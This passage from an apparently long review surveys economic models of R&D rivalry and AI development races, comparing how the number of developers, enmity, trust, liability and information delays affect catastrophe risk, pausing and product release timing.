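Rivals may also work on the wrong things. *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* (Choi and Gerlach, 2011) considers a product that needs two inventions, A and B. In its example, any team that works on A succeeds, while a team that works on B has a 50% chance of success in each period. There are two periods, and each team can work on one invention at a time. A firm that patents both inventions gets the full value of the product, and two firms that hold one patent each split it equally.

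The best plan is to start with one team on each invention, which gives an 87.5% chance of having both by the end. But a firm working on B expects 11/32 of the product's value, and it would expect 12/32 if it joined its rival on A. Both firms therefore start on A, which wastes one team's first period and lowers the chance of getting both inventions to 75%.

A single owner with two teams would have no reason to do this. But a single owner with only one team would finish just 50% of the time, so closing a laboratory would do more harm here than the rivalry does. The distortion also depends on patents, because the owner of the easy invention can block the product and demand half its value. If AI companies can't block each other like this, they have less reason to rush towards the easy parts.

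Other models of project choice differ on the direction of the bias. Das and Klein (2020) review several in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*. Klette and de Meza found that competitors take more risk than society would want. Dasgupta and Maskin assumed that unusual projects cost more, and found that competitors' projects are too similar. In a model by Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, identical firms that aren't too averse to risk choose what society would choose.

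### Dead ends that rivals explore again

The result of a failed experiment is useful to everyone working on the same problem, but the firm that ran it may prefer to keep the result secret. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that begin on a promising but risky line of research and can switch to a safer line that is worth less. A firm that discovers the risky line is a dead end switches to the safe one without telling its rival. While the rival continues with the dead end, the first firm has the safe line to itself.

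Akcigit and Liu choose numbers for their model that roughly fit drug development. On average, the two firms put 14.9 years of research into the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared everything. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million, and welfare is about 12% lower. Nearly all of the loss comes from firms repeating each other's dead ends, and very little from firms abandoning a good line too early.

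The loss is still about 12% when the safe line pays only $1 more than it costs. This is partly because the model assumes that firms gain nothing from disclosing a failure, so even a tiny advantage from silence is enough to keep them silent. In practice, scientists like to publish and employees change jobs, so a $1 advantage probably wouldn't keep many failures secret.

Firms can also tell each other about dead ends without merging. Akcigit and Liu design a scheme in which a firm that proves it has found a dead end receives a payment from its rival. When the safe line pays $1 million more than it costs, payments of $0.5 million to the weaker firm and $0.2 million to the stronger one recover the whole loss of $19.6 million. But somebody has to verify the failures. A single owner wouldn't need such a scheme, as long as its teams were honest about what hadn't worked.

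Secrecy isn't the only cause of duplication, though. In Das and Klein's model the firms can see what each other is doing, and each chooses between an established method and a new one that may not work. If both are equally good at using the new method, they share the work as well as a single owner would. If one is better at it, the weaker firm sticks with the new method for longer than a joint owner would allow, because it wants to be the one that wins. Publishing failures wouldn't cure this. (The joint owner isn't the fastest possible arrangement either, because it takes the weaker team off the new method slightly too soon to minimise the expected wait.)

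### Why several methods can be worth paying for

If nobody knows which method will work, trying several at once can be worth the extra cost. Suppose there are two methods, each with an independent 50% chance of working, and testing either takes two years and costs $20 million. Testing both instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 50% to 75%.

One team could test the two methods in turn and stop if the first one worked, for an average cost of $30 million. Two teams testing both at once would cost $40 million. The additional $10 million brings success two years sooner in the 25% of cases where only the second method works. It's therefore worth spending if a two-year delay would cost more than $40 million, as it easily would for an urgent project with a large payoff.

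Competing firms may choose the same methods. Letina (2016) studied firms that pick from a range of methods, exactly one of which will work. Several firms pursue the cheap methods and few pursue the expensive ones. In this model, a merger reduces duplication, but it also reduces the variety of methods tried, which lowers the chance of finding the one that works.

### Can one organisation run rival teams itself?

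A single owner could in principle keep all the teams, give them different methods and make them share their failures. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002) ask in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* why this wouldn't be at least as good as separate firms.

Part of their answer supports the single owner. If each project either succeeds or fails, and the research budget is fixed, a monopolist divides the money among projects in the way that is best for society, because both benefit most from maximising the chance that at least one project works. Moscarini and Squintani also found that the best arrangement was a single organisation running two laboratories.

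Competition may not increase the number of projects, either. Farrell and colleagues start from a 1987 result by Sah and Stiglitz, which assumes that firms sell identical products and compete fiercely on price. An additional success is valuable to a firm only if every other project fails, including the firm's own, so each firm decides whether to add a project based on the total number in the industry. If being the only success is worth 100, each project costs 5 and each has a 10% chance of working, the industry runs seven projects whether there are two firms or ten.

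This result breaks down when firms compete less fiercely. In another of Farrell and colleagues' examples, firms choose how much to produce and can profit from an invention even if a rival has one too. The number of projects rises until there are four firms and then falls, while welfare is highest with six. (Some of the welfare gain comes from lower prices and has nothing to do with research.)

Competition can produce too much variety in research as well as too little. A firm that expects to succeed with one method may pursue a second just to stop its rival from patenting it. If the two methods are perfect substitutes, the second success adds nothing for society.

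The case against a single owner is stronger when we consider how large organisations make decisions. In a hierarchy, a proposal may need approval at every level, so one rejection can stop it. In Farrell and colleagues' example, 20% of proposals are good, and an evaluator approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The table uses these figures to compare one organisation that has three levels of approval to three organisations that each have one evaluator and can go ahead alone.

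| | One organisation, three approvals needed | Three organisations, one approval enough |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals that somebody funds | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| Bad proposals that somebody funds | 6.4% | 78.4% |
| Share of funded proposals that are good | 46% | 23% |

The hierarchy wastes much less money, but it turns down almost four out of five good ideas. That doesn't matter much if good ideas are plentiful, because another one will get through. Farrell and colleagues assume an unlimited supply, and when evaluation is free in their model, extra levels make success more likely. If only a few methods could work, rejecting one by mistake matters much more. But when each evaluation costs 0.8 and a project costs 5, every extra level reduces the number of projects, and with more than two levels the firms do no research.

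Mergers may make this worse. In one version of the model, a firm with fewer competitors does more research and can spread the cost of management over more projects, so it chooses to have more levels.

A determined owner could avoid the problem by giving each team its own budget and letting it proceed without approval from above. The Manhattan Project, for instance, pursued several methods in parallel. This is hard to sustain when money is short and one team appears to be behind. A separate company can keep pursuing an unpopular idea as long as some investor believes in it, whereas a team inside a single project depends on managers who may all share the same view.

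### When one firm does better, and when several do

Closing all the laboratories but one is different from putting them under a single owner. Closing them makes sense mainly when they would do nearly identical work, or when each costs a lot to set up and society gains little from an earlier discovery. The case for a single owner who keeps several teams is broader. Leaving danger aside, it does better than competition when:

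- the first to finish takes nearly everything and the public gains little beyond the prize, so that rivals spend too much;
- copying is so easy that each firm waits for the others to do the work;
- rivals would hide their failures, and nobody could verify them well enough to pay for disclosure.

Several firms do better when:

- the public gains much more than the winner does, so that a single owner would spend too little and rivalry makes up some of the difference;
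- nobody knows which method will work, good ideas are scarce, and the managers of a single project would reject the unusual ones;
- firms differ in ability and the government can't tell which is best.

The last condition comes from *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002). In its model, a government decides how far a firm must get before it receives exclusive rights to finish the project. The government can also grant the rights at the start, so that there is no race. If the firms are similar and rewarding the winner costs little, having no race or a very short one is best. If rewards are costly, for example because they require high taxes or monopoly prices, the government offers a smaller prize and uses a race to keep the firms working hard. If some firms are much less efficient than others, a long race makes it unlikely that an inefficient one wins by luck.

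A government that assigned frontier AI to one company would have more information than the government in this model, since it could compare the companies' existing AI systems. But the company that is best at today's methods might not be the best at whatever replaces them.

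## Models of how the number of AI developers affects safety

In most models where AI developers can speed up by taking fewer precautions, having fewer developers is safer. In one such model, the danger is greatest with two developers.

### Cutting safety to win

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

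A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0.4, a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster, and if e is 1, it is just as bad.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

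s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Two teams would choose full safety.

If every team knows every capability and the leader is ahead by Δ with safety level s, the second team could overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster.

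The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.4 | Five teams, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 16% | 36% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 19% | 39% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk. Ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks. The risk ranking of the other two information levels can reverse when enmity and μ are both low.

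Adding teams can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At μ = 4 and e = 0.4, the risk is 4.1% with two teams and 1.9% with five. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a special case and advise encouraging teams to merge.

Reducing enmity could lower the risk as much as a merger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. Suppose the firms see donating the profits as 40% as bad as a disaster, since the money goes to causes they only partly share. By the paper's formula, a pledge of about 71% of the profits cuts enmity from 1 to 0.4. With five teams that know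 each other's capabilities, the risk falls from 67% to 39%, slightly below the 42% that a merger into two teams would achieve. But the pledge works only if the winner keeps it, and a company with AI that powerful might be able to obstruct the courts.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no budgets, so a merger doesn't give anyone more to work with. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is closer to the question of consolidation because its firms have scarce resources. They divide these between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom (a catastrophe that harms everyone) but slows the work down. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift towards speed. This makes AGI arrive sooner and raises the conditional doom risk, the chance that AGI ends in doom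 once somebody builds it.

A much simpler example than theirs, with invented numbers, produces the same pattern:

- The share of its resources that a firm spends on speed is also the chance of doom if that firm is first. A firm that spends 25% on speed runs a 25% risk.
- If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take one year on average. At 25% it takes four years.
- The first firm to build AGI safely gets 100 and the others get nothing. Doom costs every firm 100, whoever caused it.
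- Firms discount the future at 5% a year.

The table shows the equilibrium for different numbers of firms. The last column shows what AGI is worth to each firm when it arrives, before anyone knows who has won or whether it is safe.

| Firms | Share spent on speed (and chance of doom) | Expected wait | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 8.6 years | +76.8 |
| 2 | 21.4% | 4.7 years | +18.0 |
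| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27.8% | 3.6 years | −13.4 |

A lone firm hurries only because it wants the prize sooner, while a firm with rivals also hurries to win it before they do. This second motive appears with the second firm and grows more slowly as others join, so in this example merging two firms into one reduces the risk more than merging five into two.

### The critical market size

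Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build AGI. Firms expect to gain from AGI's arrival when the market has fewer than a critical number of firms, and to lose when it has more. In their example the critical number is three, so with five firms, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI, but they all race anyway.

According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In the example, when five firms race, each has an expected payoff of −11.4 after discounting. A firm that left while the other four carried on as before would have an expected payoff of −22.7. This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while building it. They might also sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each of them.

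The critical size also determines what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner. Below the critical size, though, the conditional doom risk falls, and above it the risk rises. Doubling every firm's resources in the example changes the risk as follows:

- With one firm, it falls from 11.6% to 9.0%.
- With two, it falls from 21.4% to 20.8%.
- With three, it stays at 25.0%.
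- With five, it rises from 27.8% to 28.2%.

The sign changes because speed both improves a firm's chance of beating its rivals and brings AGI forward for everyone. When firms have plenty of resources, AGI is already close, so a bit more speed doesn't bring it forward by much. This makes speed less attractive to a firm that wants AGI soon, so it moves resources to safety. A firm that would rather AGI came later now has less reason to avoid speed, so it spends a larger share of its resources on it.

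With these numbers, risk changes little, at least with more than one firm, while the expected wait roughly halves. Whether risk rises or falls still matters for policies such as limits on computing power. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can develop AI both quickly and safely. The order matters because supporting a crowded industry would make it both faster and more dangerous.

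### When consolidation, commitment and a public project help

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, limits on resources, commitments by firms and a cautious public project can each raise welfare "in some environments", but not that one firm is always best.

Whether consolidation helps depends on how much the public stands to gain from safe AGI and lose from doom. If safe AGI in the example is worth 1,000 to society and doom is a loss of 100, two firms produce slightly more expected welfare than one (620 against 609), because the lone firm is too slow. If safe AGI is worth 100 and doom is a loss of 1,000, expected welfare is −175 with five firms, −109 with two and −19 with one. Consolidation helps a lot in this second case, but society would still be better off if the single firm never started.

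A common rule does better in this second case. A planner would spend 3.4% on speed and accept an average wait of 29 years, for an expected welfare of +25. A limit of 3.4% on every firm produces exactly that result, whether there is one firm or five. (This assumes that the regulator can measure spending on speed, which would be hard when the same experiment can serve both purposes.)

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm can credibly commit to more caution, its rivals slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In the two-firm example, each firm spends 21.4% on speed and has an expected payoff of 14.6. If one commits to 15%, the other cuts its share to 19.6%, and the overall risk falls to 17.6%. The committed firm's payoff rises only to 15.0, while its rival's rises to 21.7. If the firm committed to 10% instead, its payoff would be 12.4, below the original 14.6. If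 a rule held both firms to 15%, each would get 20.6.

In Gan's model, rivals can slow down or speed up when one lab holds back, depending on how large the prize is.

UChicago Harris reports that a cautious public project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The first effect is easy to reproduce in the two-firm example. If a government adds a third project that is as large as each firm but spends only 10% on speed, the overall risk falls from 21.4% to 20.3%, because the careful project sometimes wins. However, the private firms become slightly less careful and raise the share they spend on speed to 22.6%, because they have one more rival to beat.

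That changes if the public project shares its gains. Suppose each private firm receives 50 when the public project succeeds. The firms then lose less if the public project wins, so they cut their share to 20.3%, and the overall risk falls to 18.2%. Whether a public project reduces racing among private firms may therefore depend on who benefits from its success as well as on how carefully it works.

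### Why two could be the most dangerous number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of developers, although he also co-wrote the market-size model. In his model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown threshold they trigger a catastrophe. The threshold is the same for all developers, so the risk depends only on whichever developer has the loosest restrictions.

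If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α),

where x is looseness, N is the number of developers, and α measures how decisive a small advantage is. A catastrophe costs each developer 1, winning is worth π, and losing is worth 0.

A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium, if no developer randomises its level of care, all of them are equally careful, and the one that most wants to win determines how careful they are.

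When developers are evenly matched, one that loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. With α = 30, this is 7.5 points against one rival but only 4.8 points against four, because there are more opponents to beat. The added risk of dying in a catastrophe is the same in both cases ("dead is dead", as Polborn puts it). More rivals therefore weaken the incentive to loosen restrictions, as long as winning isn't worth more than avoiding a catastrophe (π is at most 1). A lone developer would choose the loosest restrictions that are completely safe.

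In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth only 0.1. With α = 30, his formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 32% with five. With α = 3, the chances are 6.7% and 4.5%.

The formula exaggerates the benefit of having five developers because it only tests whether one would gain by loosening its restrictions very slightly. At a risk of 32%, one of the five could loosen its restrictions by 5% and raise its chance of winning from 20% to 52%, which is worth the extra danger. Polborn's full equilibrium condition also rules out larger changes like this, and solving it for this case gives a risk of about 38%. With α = 3, the corrected figure is 4.7%. Two developers is still the worst number in both cases, but with α = 30 the risk is only about 4 percentage points higher than with five.

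These are also the safest equilibria. There is always another in which everybody removes every restriction, because no developer can reduce the risk alone.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The most important difference between the models is whether an AI built by a developer that loses the race can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's cuts to safety do harm only if it wins. More rivals make each team less likely to win, so it has less reason to avoid cutting safety. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer endangers everyone even if it loses.

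Polborn's result reverses if we keep his contest but assume that only the winner's AI can be dangerous. The expected harm from loosening safety is then divided by the number of developers, N, and the temptation to be reckless becomes proportional to (N − 1)/N. This is 0.5 with two developers and 0.8 with five, so five developers are more reckless than two.

Polborn also assumes that the developers' risks are perfectly linked. A level of looseness that is safe for one is safe for all, so five equally loose developers are no more dangerous than one. If their AI systems could fail independently, adding developers would itself raise the risk. In the α = 3 case, with everyone's behaviour unchanged, two developers with a 6.7% risk each would create a 13% chance of catastrophe, and five with a 4.7% risk each would create a 22% chance.

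The effect of adding developers also depends on how much they value winning. By Polborn's formula, five developers are more reckless than two if they value winning more than three times as much as avoiding a catastrophe. That preference seems odd if the catastrophe is extinction, but it's easier to imagine if it's a severe economic disruption that a company's owners expect to survive.

Frontier AI has some features of both models. Several developers have powerful AI systems in use at the same time, and a careless company in third place could cause a disaster, as in Polborn's model. But the developers' systems differ, so their risks are probably only partly linked. And if the first developer to reach some level of capability could stop the others from catching up, that developer's safety would matter most, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

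### From five developers to two, and from two to one

The table puts the models side by side. The rows use different invented numbers, so only the changes within each row mean anything.

| Model | Five | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (capabilities known, μ = 2, e = 1) | 67% | 42% | 0% |
| The fixed-pool example | 28% | 21% | 12% |
| Polborn (α = 30, π = 0.1) | 38% | 42% | 0% |

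Going from five developers to two clearly improves safety in the first two rows and slightly reduces it in the third. Gan's calibrated model matches the first two rows, although its labs each have their own computing power instead of dividing a fixed pool. On balance, a partial merger probably reduces the risk, but this depends on untested assumptions. The effect also depends on which developers merge. In Polborn's model, combining four cautious developers does not reduce the risk if the fifth is the reckless one.

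All three rows favour one developer over two, but the zeros in the last column follow from an assumption. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in Polborn's, the only reason to take a risk is to beat a rival, so a lone developer takes none. In the fixed-pool example, the lone firm wants its profits sooner and accepts a 12% chance of doom to get them. A real single project might also have managers with deadlines or a government that wants results. The models therefore support the claim that ending the rivalry removes one cause of recklessness, but they provide very little evidence about how careful a single project would be overall.

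If China answered an American merger with one of its own, the world would have two projects, which is the worst number in Polborn's model. Armstrong and colleagues' model is more favourable to replacing several companies with two national projects, but only if enmity stays the same. In their results, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 produce a 39% risk, while two national projects with enough enmity that each sees the other's victory as no better than a disaster produce a 42% risk.

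## Models of when rival developers stop or release

In most of the models so far, developers choose their speed or safety once, before they can see what their rivals do. Real companies can watch each other and change their plans. They can stop, pause until safety research catches up, or delay a finished product for testing. Three economics papers from 2026 model these choices, and in all three, rivals sometimes show restraint without merging.

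### How far two rivals go before they stop

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such a pause is hard to arrange. In its model, two firms each advance their technology by one level a year until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. While the leader is advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the leader's level and disappears once both firms have stopped. It's as if the disaster strikes at some unknown level of technology, so a firm that stays at its current level can't trigger it.

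Suppose the rival has already stopped. A firm that earns π a year and discounts the future at rate r can stop now and keep a stream of profits worth π/r. If it advances for a short time Δ instead, two things change:

- Its profits grow at some rate g, which adds g × Δ × π/r to their value.
- It runs a risk λ × Δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of λ × Δ × π/r.

The firm continues while g, the proportional rise in profits from further progress, is greater than λ, the added risk of disaster, and stops when the two are equal. The discount rate cancels out, so it doesn't affect the decision. For example, the firm would continue if another month of progress would permanently raise profits by 2% and add a 1% risk of disaster.

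To see how this works with two rivals, take some invented numbers. The firms divide a fixed total profit, and firm 1's share is

e^(0.4·t₁) / (e^(0.4·t₁) + e^(0.4·t₂)),

where t₁ and t₂ are the firms' levels. The hazard is 0.02t a year when the leader is at level t. With this formula, a firm's profit grows at 0.4 times its rival's share, because all of its gains come from the rival's customers.

In the first case, a lone firm advances while its rival is stuck at level 0. The rival's share shrinks as the firm advances, so the firm has less left to take. It stops at the level t where 0.4/(e^(0.4t) + 1) = 0.02t, which is about 3.7. The chance of a disaster by then is 13%.

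If both firms advance together, each keeps half the market, so the growth rate stays at 0.2. The hazard reaches 0.2 at level 10, and the chance that a disaster has happened by then is 63%.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leader ends up somewhere between these two levels. It can't end up below 3.7. A rival that has made some progress holds more of the market than one stuck at 0, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much to gain from continuing as the lone firm did. The two firms also wouldn't stop together at a lower level, because each would gain by continuing a little after the other stopped.

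The upper limit is level 10 because neither firm wants to go further and either can end the race there. If a firm stops at level 5, its rival carries on to 6.7 and takes about two thirds of the market. If it stops at level 10, its rival has no reason to continue and stops as well. The firms may also stop sooner. At a discount rate of 10%, in one equilibrium one firm stops at about 7.2 and the other at about 8.2, with a 49% chance of disaster.

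Greater danger makes these firms more careful. If the hazard doubles at every level, the limits fall to 2.6 and 5, and the chance of a disaster by the upper limit falls from 63% to 39%.

Unlike a merged company, the lone firm that Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist still has a competitor with an old product, and it advances to take that competitor's customers. A merged company that owned both firms would gain nothing by moving customers between them and, with a fixed total profit, would stop at level 0. So in this example, rivals go further than a merged company would, even in their most cautious outcome.

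### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, by contrast, that danger does not slow a race. As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a developer that holds back still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, but here the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a developer holds back.

Suppose the first developer to deploy gains 100 if there is no disaster, the second gains nothing, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 = −120, and letting the rival deploy first is worth 0 − 200 = −200. Going first would be better by 80 even if the loss were a million, because a developer faces the same expected loss whoever deploys first.

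This depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the first developer does. If one developer's holding back led the other to do the same, holding back would be worth 0, and nobody would accept −120. The two papers therefore differ mostly on whether a developer that stops can expect its rival to stop too.

### Slow news and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers and is still exposed to the hazard from its rival. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is short, both firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the earlier upper limit. As the delay gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

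They then add distrust by having each firm believe that its rival might be a reckless type that never stops, so stopping first could mean giving up the market for nothing. The table applies their formulas to two cases. In both, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25% a year. The first case uses the paper's own numbers, and the second has a lower hazard and less patient firms.

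| | Hazard 1.0 a year, discount rate 10% | Hazard 0.6 a year, discount rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each firm if both stop now (years of current profit) | 10 | 3.3 |
| Value to each firm if both race until disaster | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Average delay above which endless racing is possible, with full trust | 15 years | 2.3 years |
| Trust needed if news takes a year on average | 11% | 58% |

Trust here is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop at all. If trust is below the level in the last row, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In the first case, stopping is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance that its rival will follow is enough to make stopping worthwhile for a firm. In the second case, the gain is smaller, so a firm must think its rival is more likely than not to follow.

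Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop. In the first case, with trust at only about 8%, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment if news takes more than 2.3 years. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, that agreement fails because each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 7 months, news is fast enough that a firm would stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow.

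Better information doesn't help against a rival that really is reckless. If each of two firms independently has an 80% chance of being willing to stop, there's a 36% chance that at least one isn't, and in this model a single reckless firm makes disaster certain. A merger or a binding rule could help if it covers the reckless firm.

These results also assume that the danger ends when development does, but models already in use could remain dangerous. In that case, a firm compares the growth of its profit with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with each level. The increase in risk then restrains the firm, while a high existing risk makes it less careful because it has less to lose. In the earlier example with a discount rate of 5%, two firms at the same level would want to stop at any level below 2.5, but not above it.

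### Pausing while safety research catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, also lets firms pause and restart, and adds safety research that advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and a pause doesn't remove that danger until safety research catches up. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

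For an illustration, suppose that a year of progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at 20%. Safety research moves at half of top speed, the discount rate is 25%, and the hazard is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety. There are then three possibilities:

- **Only racing can last.** If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by half of (30% − 20%), or 5 percentage points a year. With a hazard below 5% a year, both prefer to race.
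- **Racing and pacing can both last.** With a hazard between 5% and 15%, both firms are better off if they both pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.
- **Only pacing can last.** A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 30%, or 15 percentage points of growth a year. With a hazard above 15%, it would slow down anyway, so permanent racing by both isn't an equilibrium.

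Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less by keeping to its speed. If safety research moved at 80% of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 6%.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either starts racing, both race forever. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. If rivals see a new model only when it is released, some time after it was developed, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. The table shows how long the lag between development and release can be before firms stop pacing. It also shows how long evenly matched firms will wait for safety research if the technology is already ahead of it.

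| Hazard when ahead of safety | What can last if nothing is hidden | Longest wait for safety to catch up | Longest hidden lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Only racing | None | None |
| 6% a year | Racing or pacing | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10% a year | Racing or pacing | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 20% a year | Only pacing | 3.3 years | Any lag |

If safety research is too far behind, even firms willing to slow down will race, because the pause needed would be too long to be worthwhile. An agreement to slow down might therefore work early in a race and fail later. If firms can hide development, both may also end up racing at any level of hazard, including 20%. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, inside the companies so that rivals could learn about a new model before its release.

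The paper doesn't include a merged firm, but its profit formula implies that a single profit-seeking developer might race where two rivals would pace. An owner who kept both products at the same level would face the same choice as the two rivals, and would pace whenever the hazard was above 5%. An owner who put everything into one product would keep the full 30% growth, with no rival's progress to offset it, and so would race at any hazard below 15%. At a 10% hazard, putting everything into one product is also more profitable than keeping both at the same level. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a lone product's profits would keep growing at 30%. If much of that growth came from taking a rival's customers, the merged owner would lose this reason to race.

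### When a monopolist releases at the right time

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a developer with a finished product that might be unsafe. The developer can release the product now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately for one period first. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the developer withdraws it and it does no further harm.

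A monopolist's choice matches society's when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If each period of safe use brings the firm 1 and its customers C, and an unsafe product does total harm D, its liability L should be

L = D / (1 + C).

For example, in each of two periods, a safe product earns the firm $1 billion and is worth another $4 billion to its customers. An unsafe one does $50 billion of harm. The firm gets a fifth of the benefit, so it should pay a fifth of the harm, or $10 billion. The table shows expected payoffs when there is a 20% risk that the product is unsafe and the test catches 80% of unsafe products.

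| | Release now ($ billion) | Test first ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Society | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Firm liable for $2 billion | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Firm liable for $10 billion | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Firm liable for $50 billion | −8.4 | −1.2 |

With a liability of $2 billion, the firm releases at once, which is bad for society. With a liability of $10 billion, each of its payoffs is a fifth of society's, so it makes the right choice. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would never release the product, and society would lose the $2 billion it could have gained by testing first.

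This works well for harms that a company can pay for. In this example, a $50 trillion catastrophe would call for a liability of $10 trillion, which no company could pay, and after an extinction there would be nobody to collect it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability would still deter such disasters, because a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. That seems right if most failures would be survivable, but a developer that expects no failure to be survivable has little reason to worry about a lawsuit.

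### Releasing too early

Even if liability is set correctly, competition can lead to the wrong release date. Choi and colleagues assume that the firm that releases first gains a lasting advantage, for example because it gathers data from users or because users find switching inconvenient.

Suppose there are two firms, the risk is 10%, a perfect test is available, and either both products are safe or neither is. Liability is $10 billion as before, and firms that release at the same time share profits and liability equally. Each firm expects $0.45 billion if both wait for the test and $0.40 billion if both release early. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market a first mover would keep.

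| First mover's later market share | Payoff from releasing early alone ($ billion) | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases ($ billion) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.395 | 0.405 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.36 | Either both wait or both release early |
| 75% | 0.575 | 0.225 | Both release early |

At 75%, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and society loses $0.5 billion compared with waiting. At 60%, neither firm wants to release first, but each would release early if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A single owner of both firms would wait in all three cases, as would separate firms if a rule required them to finish testing.

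Two rival firms are more tempted to release early when their technology is similar. Their products are then likely to be either both safe or both unsafe, so a firm whose product is safe will probably face a safe competitor later, which makes a head start worth more. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest supporting open-weight models, which weaken the first mover's advantage, and giving academic researchers more computing power to try different approaches.

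### Waiting for the other firm to go first

The opposite failure occurs when tests are unreliable. If two firms' products are similar, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe from the other's release. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first.

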